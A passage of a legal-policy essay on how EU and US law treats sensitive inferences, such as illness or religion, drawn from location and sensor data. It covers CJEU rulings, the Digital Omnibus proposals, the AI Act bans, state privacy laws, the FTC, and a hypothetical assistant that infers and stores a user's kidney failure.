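Article 9 of the GDPR left some doubt about inferences because it refers to data "revealing" political opinions but data "concerning" health, which could suggest that health data needs a more direct link to the illness. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this distinction in *Case C-184/20 Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022). Lithuania required heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published much of each declaration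 online, including their partner's name. A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it, so the court ruled that publishing it counted as processing sensitive data.

The court went further in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024). A competitor sued a German pharmacist who sold medicines on Amazon, because customers had no chance to consent to the use of their health data. The court decided that a customer's name, address and order are health data even if the medicine needs no prescription. This applies even though the customer might be buying for someone else, or the link to an illness is only probable.

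This reasoning fits telemetry well. Location data that places someone beside a dialysis clinic three mornings a week points to an illness at least as strongly as a packet of heartburn tablets does. A healthy nurse who works at the clinic would probably get the same protection for her location history as a patient would. The location history of a driver who takes a patient there could count as health data about the patient, if somebody can identify the patient.

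It is less clear where the protection ends, because the court set no minimum probability. A week of wrist movements can slightly raise the estimated chance that someone will develop Parkinson's disease, so on a literal reading every fitness tracker collects health data about everyone who wears it. In a 2023 case about Facebook, the court also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, Article 9 covers the whole set. A year of location data with one visit to a mosque might then be sensitive from beginning to end. Lawyers reacted with articles such as JD Supra's *Is everything sensitive data?*

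A court could reasonably treat accelerometer readings as health data only once a company analyses them for signs of illness. In the Lithuanian and German cases, a reader needed only everyday knowledge to infer the sensitive fact from the data, whereas inferring Parkinson's from accelerometer readings takes a trained model. But under this approach, old recordings would have weaker protection until someone analysed them.

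For now, companies can't avoid Article 9 just by deleting the "health" column from a database. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis, in *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data*, advises them to check whether their software uses other data as a substitute for health data, and notes that checking may be especially difficult with machine learning.

### Proposals to narrow the protection

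In November 2025 the European Commission came close to proposing that the EU reverse these rulings. According to IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act*, a leaked draft of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, limited Article 9 to data that "directly revealed" a sensitive fact about someone.

The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research organisation, gave a workplace example. A courier company that tracks its employees' phones might notice that one of them regularly visits a health clinic at lunchtime, and infer that the employee is ill. Under the draft, this inference would have lost its special protection, and the company could have kept it for decisions about promotions. The rest of the GDPR would still have required the company to have a legal ground for keeping the record, but one that was easier to meet.

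The Commission dropped the change to the scope of sensitive data before it published its proposed GDPR amendments. Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), was "quite relieved", as Newman reported in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* (2025).

The remaining proposals are not yet law. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and rejected the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the agreement. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. The two sides can negotiate only after that. The court's broad reading stands until they agree on something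 else.

One part of the package that could still matter for assistants is the Commission's proposed exception to Article 9 for "residual" sensitive data in AI, described in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The Brussels Times article *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the member states' version covers both the development and operation of AI systems, with added safeguards. An exception for leftover data would help a developer who failed to remove some medical details from a training set. It is a poor fit for an assistant that infers an illness and saves it, though the final wording may differ.

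Some in the industry still want to narrow Article 9 itself. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank with corporate members, proposed in *Simplification that Delivers* (2026) that special protection should depend on how a company uses the data, what it intends and the risk of harm. Solove has similarly argued for regulating data by harm and risk instead of type. This approach would sensibly treat a step counter differently from an insurer that searches step counts for heart failure. But a company's intentions offer little protection if someone steals the data, as happened at Gravy Analytics.

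### The AI Act's bans

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited companies from using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It also prohibits them from using biometric data to sort people by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation.

These bans cover only some telemetry. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about someone's body or behaviour produced by technical processing. A call centre that uses employees' voices or heart rates to infer anger would probably break the ban. The Act does not count tiredness or pain as emotions, so a haulage company may check its drivers for fatigue. Location and message content are not biometric data. A company could therefore infer from a calendar and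 a location history that an employee is miserable without breaking this ban, though it would still have to comply with the GDPR.

Location also falls outside the AI Act's ban on biometric sorting. The Act prohibits software from inferring someone's religion from their face, but not from their weekly visits to a mosque. The ban's list of traits omits illness, pregnancy and income, so the ban would not cover a system that inferred pregnancy from the way someone walks.

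| Inference | Banned by the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| An employee's anger, from voice or heart rate | Yes, unless for medical or safety reasons |
| A lorry driver's fatigue, from head movements | No |
| A watch owner's mood at home, from heart rate | No |
| A person's religion, from their face | Yes |
| A person's religion, from visits to a mosque | No |
| Kidney failure, from visits to a clinic | No |

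The Act also sets requirements for high-risk AI, which includes many systems employers use to manage staff. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that took effect on 27 July delayed them, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. A delivery company that ranks its drivers by expected absence therefore has longer to prepare. The amendments left in place the Act's main provisions, as described in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

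### Inferences in American law

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Its best-known health privacy law, HIPAA, covers doctors, hospitals, health insurers and their contractors, but not most apps that infer an illness from phone data. Legal protection for these inferences therefore depends largely on state law.

The California Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information if a company draws them to build a profile of someone's characteristics or behaviour. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that companies must include their inferences about a person when that person asks for their data. Few laws give people this much access to inferences about them. But companies usually don't need consent to draw inferences, and they can argue that they don't have to delete them, because the right to deletion covers information collected "from" the consumer.

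Californians can also limit how a company uses their sensitive data, but only if the company uses it to infer characteristics about them. OpenAI's promise not to process sensitive data for that purpose closely follows the wording of this rule, so it may be more standard legal language than a description of what OpenAI's models infer.

Regulations that took effect in January 2026 come closer to governing the inference itself. A company covered by the California law must assess the risks before it uses software to infer someone's health, finances or behaviour from their presence in a sensitive place, such as a clinic or a place of worship. The same applies to inferences from systematic monitoring of employees and students. The company must weigh the harm against the benefits, but it still doesn't have to ask the person's permission.

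Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, is much stricter. Its definition of consumer health data includes facts about health that a company infers from other information, using methods "including algorithms or machine learning". The act also counts inferring data as collecting it, so a company may infer an illness only with consent, or as far as necessary to provide something the person has requested. Selling the inference requires a signed authorisation. People can sue under the state's consumer protection law, which gives companies more reason to comply than if only officials could enforce the act. However, the act doesn't protect people as employees, so the courier in the Ada Lovelace Institute's example would need a different law.

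Anthropic wrote its *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy* for Washington and states with similar laws. The policy lists precise location and "other information that may be used to infer or derive consumer health data" among the data Anthropic collects. The list doesn't separately mention health conclusions that Claude itself draws from such data, though some of its categories, such as information about conditions and diagnoses, are broad enough to include them.

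Colorado's privacy rules restrict "sensitive data inferences", which IAPP's *Privacy by proxy* illustrates with religion inferred from a phone's visit to a mosque. A company can draw such an inference about an adult without consent if the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable person, but it must delete the inference within 24 hours and may not share it or use it for anything else. Concord's *State Privacy Laws Cover Data Collection, Not AI Inferences* (2026) argues that most state laws still leave a gap around inferences, though this is starting to change. California's law is an obvious exception, and Concord sells privacy software, so it has a commercial reason to worry its readers.

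At the federal level, the FTC can act against unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury. In the Gravy Analytics case, the FTC treated the sale of sensitive inferences as a separate unfair practice. The test is flexible because it doesn't depend on a list of sensitive data, but the FTC has to prove injury case by case.

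Uncertain inferences make that harder. In 2023 a federal judge in Idaho dismissed the FTC's first complaint against Kochava, another location broker. The judge noted that a phone's owner who visits an oncology clinic might have cancer, or might have a friend or relative who does. The FTC filed a more detailed complaint, and the judge let it proceed in 2024. The Court of Justice faced a similar doubt about who would take the medicines the pharmacist sold, but protected the data anyway. A broker in Europe therefore gains little by arguing that its inferences may be wrong, while in the United States the argument can at least delay a case.

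### A right to reasonable inferences

None of these rules gives companies a general duty to show that their inferences are sound. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford proposed such a duty in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They argued that the GDPR gives people weaker rights over what a company concludes about them than over the data they supply, and called inferences "economy class" personal data.

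The proposed right to reasonable inferences would apply to high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy, damage someone's reputation, or are hard to verify but used in important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and methods are accurate and reliable. The person affected could then challenge the inference as unreasonable.

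Suppose a life insurer wants to charge more to anyone whose phone spends three mornings a week beside a dialysis clinic. Kidney failure is relevant to life insurance, but the insurer would have to justify using location data that people shared for other reasons. It would also have to report how many of the people it labels as dialysis patients are actually nurses or drivers, and it couldn't use the label if it had never checked. A nurse who was charged too much could demand a correction.

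The rulings of 2022 and 2024 have filled part of the gap that Wachter and Mittelstadt identified, because they made clear that Article 9 covers sensitive facts that someone could deduce. Article 9 still doesn't cover income, and explicit consent can make an unreliable inference lawful under it. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, but this requirement is hard to apply to a prediction about an illness that may appear in ten years.

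Companies object that explaining their methods would reveal trade secrets. That worry is reasonable when it comes to publishing a model's details, but much less so for error rates, which a regulator could also inspect in confidence. In the United States, the right would also face a constitutional objection. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing, partly because the Court treated the use of such data as protected speech.

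A more serious objection is that people can't challenge inferences they don't know about. Solove and Hartzog (2024) argue in *Kafka in the Age of AI* that giving individuals more control over their data won't remedy their powerlessness. Their argument counts against the right to challenge an inference afterwards, since a person with a watch, a phone and a car could have thousands to check. The duty to justify inferences beforehand avoids this problem, because a regulator could enforce it without any action by the people affected.

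Requiring inferences to be reliable also doesn't prevent harmful inferences that are true. The group that exposed the Catholic priest's sexual orientation had inferred it correctly. A right to reasonable inferences could forbid that inference only by ruling out the data or the purpose, and people disagree about which data and purposes are acceptable. Companies might even collect more data to make their inferences reliable enough to meet the requirement.

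An insurer can justify a formula it has chosen, but the developer of a general language model can't write a justification for every conclusion the model might reach about millions of users, a problem that was less pressing in 2019. The developer could instead justify types of use, for example by testing how often its assistant is wrong when it infers an illness from location. Tech Policy Press' *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* similarly argues for using enforceable impact assessments to regulate what models can infer, as well as regulating the data itself.

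### An assistant that infers an illness and keeps a record

Suppose an assistant that runs on a developer's servers has a user's permission to read their location. It infers that the user has kidney failure, tells only the user, and saves the inference in its memory. Whether this is lawful depends on where the user lives and what they asked the assistant for.

| Rules | Inferring the illness | Keeping the record |
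|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Needs explicit consent or another exception | Needs the same, and the user can see, correct or often erase it |
| AI Act bans | Not covered | Not covered |
| California | Allowed without consent, but may need a risk assessment | Allowed, but the user can ask to see it |
| Washington | Needs consent, unless the user's request makes it necessary | Needs the same, and the user can have it deleted |
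| Colorado | Allowed without consent if the purpose is obvious | Needs consent after 24 hours |
| FTC | Allowed unless it is likely to cause substantial injury | The same, so poor security could make it unfair |

Under the GDPR, deriving a fact about someone and storing it both count as processing, so it makes little difference if the assistant tells only the user. A user who agrees to share their location has not given explicit consent to the use of health data. The developer could ask in advance whether the assistant may infer health conditions from other data. But the broader the question, the less users know about what they are agreeing to, which is Solove's criticism of consent.

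Washington's rule comes closest of these to banning unrequested inferences. An assistant can use a user's illness to find holiday towns with dialysis clinics, because the request depends on it, but it can't infer the illness without consent when the user only asks for a weather forecast. Keeping a permanent record of the illness is harder to justify than using it once, because planning the holiday doesn't require one.

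Whether the model discloses an inference matters more to the FTC, which would struggle to show that a private message to the patient caused substantial injury. It could have a stronger case if the developer used the record for advertising or left it where a hacker could copy it.

The strict rules can also hinder useful warnings. An assistant that notices an irregular pulse while drawing a sleep chart is processing health data, and the GDPR's exception for protecting someone's life applies only if the person is unable to consent. The developer therefore needs permission for such warnings before the assistant finds anything. A watch app that already asks for consent to use heart data can get this permission easily, but it is harder for a general assistant that was given only a spreadsheet.

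None of these forms of consent works in the driver's case. If the assistant infers from the driver's phone that a passenger has kidney failure, the driver can't give explicit consent for the passenger. Washington's exception doesn't apply either, because the request has to come from the person whose health data is involved. The developer would have to find the passenger to ask for permission, and so identify a patient it otherwise had no reason to know about.
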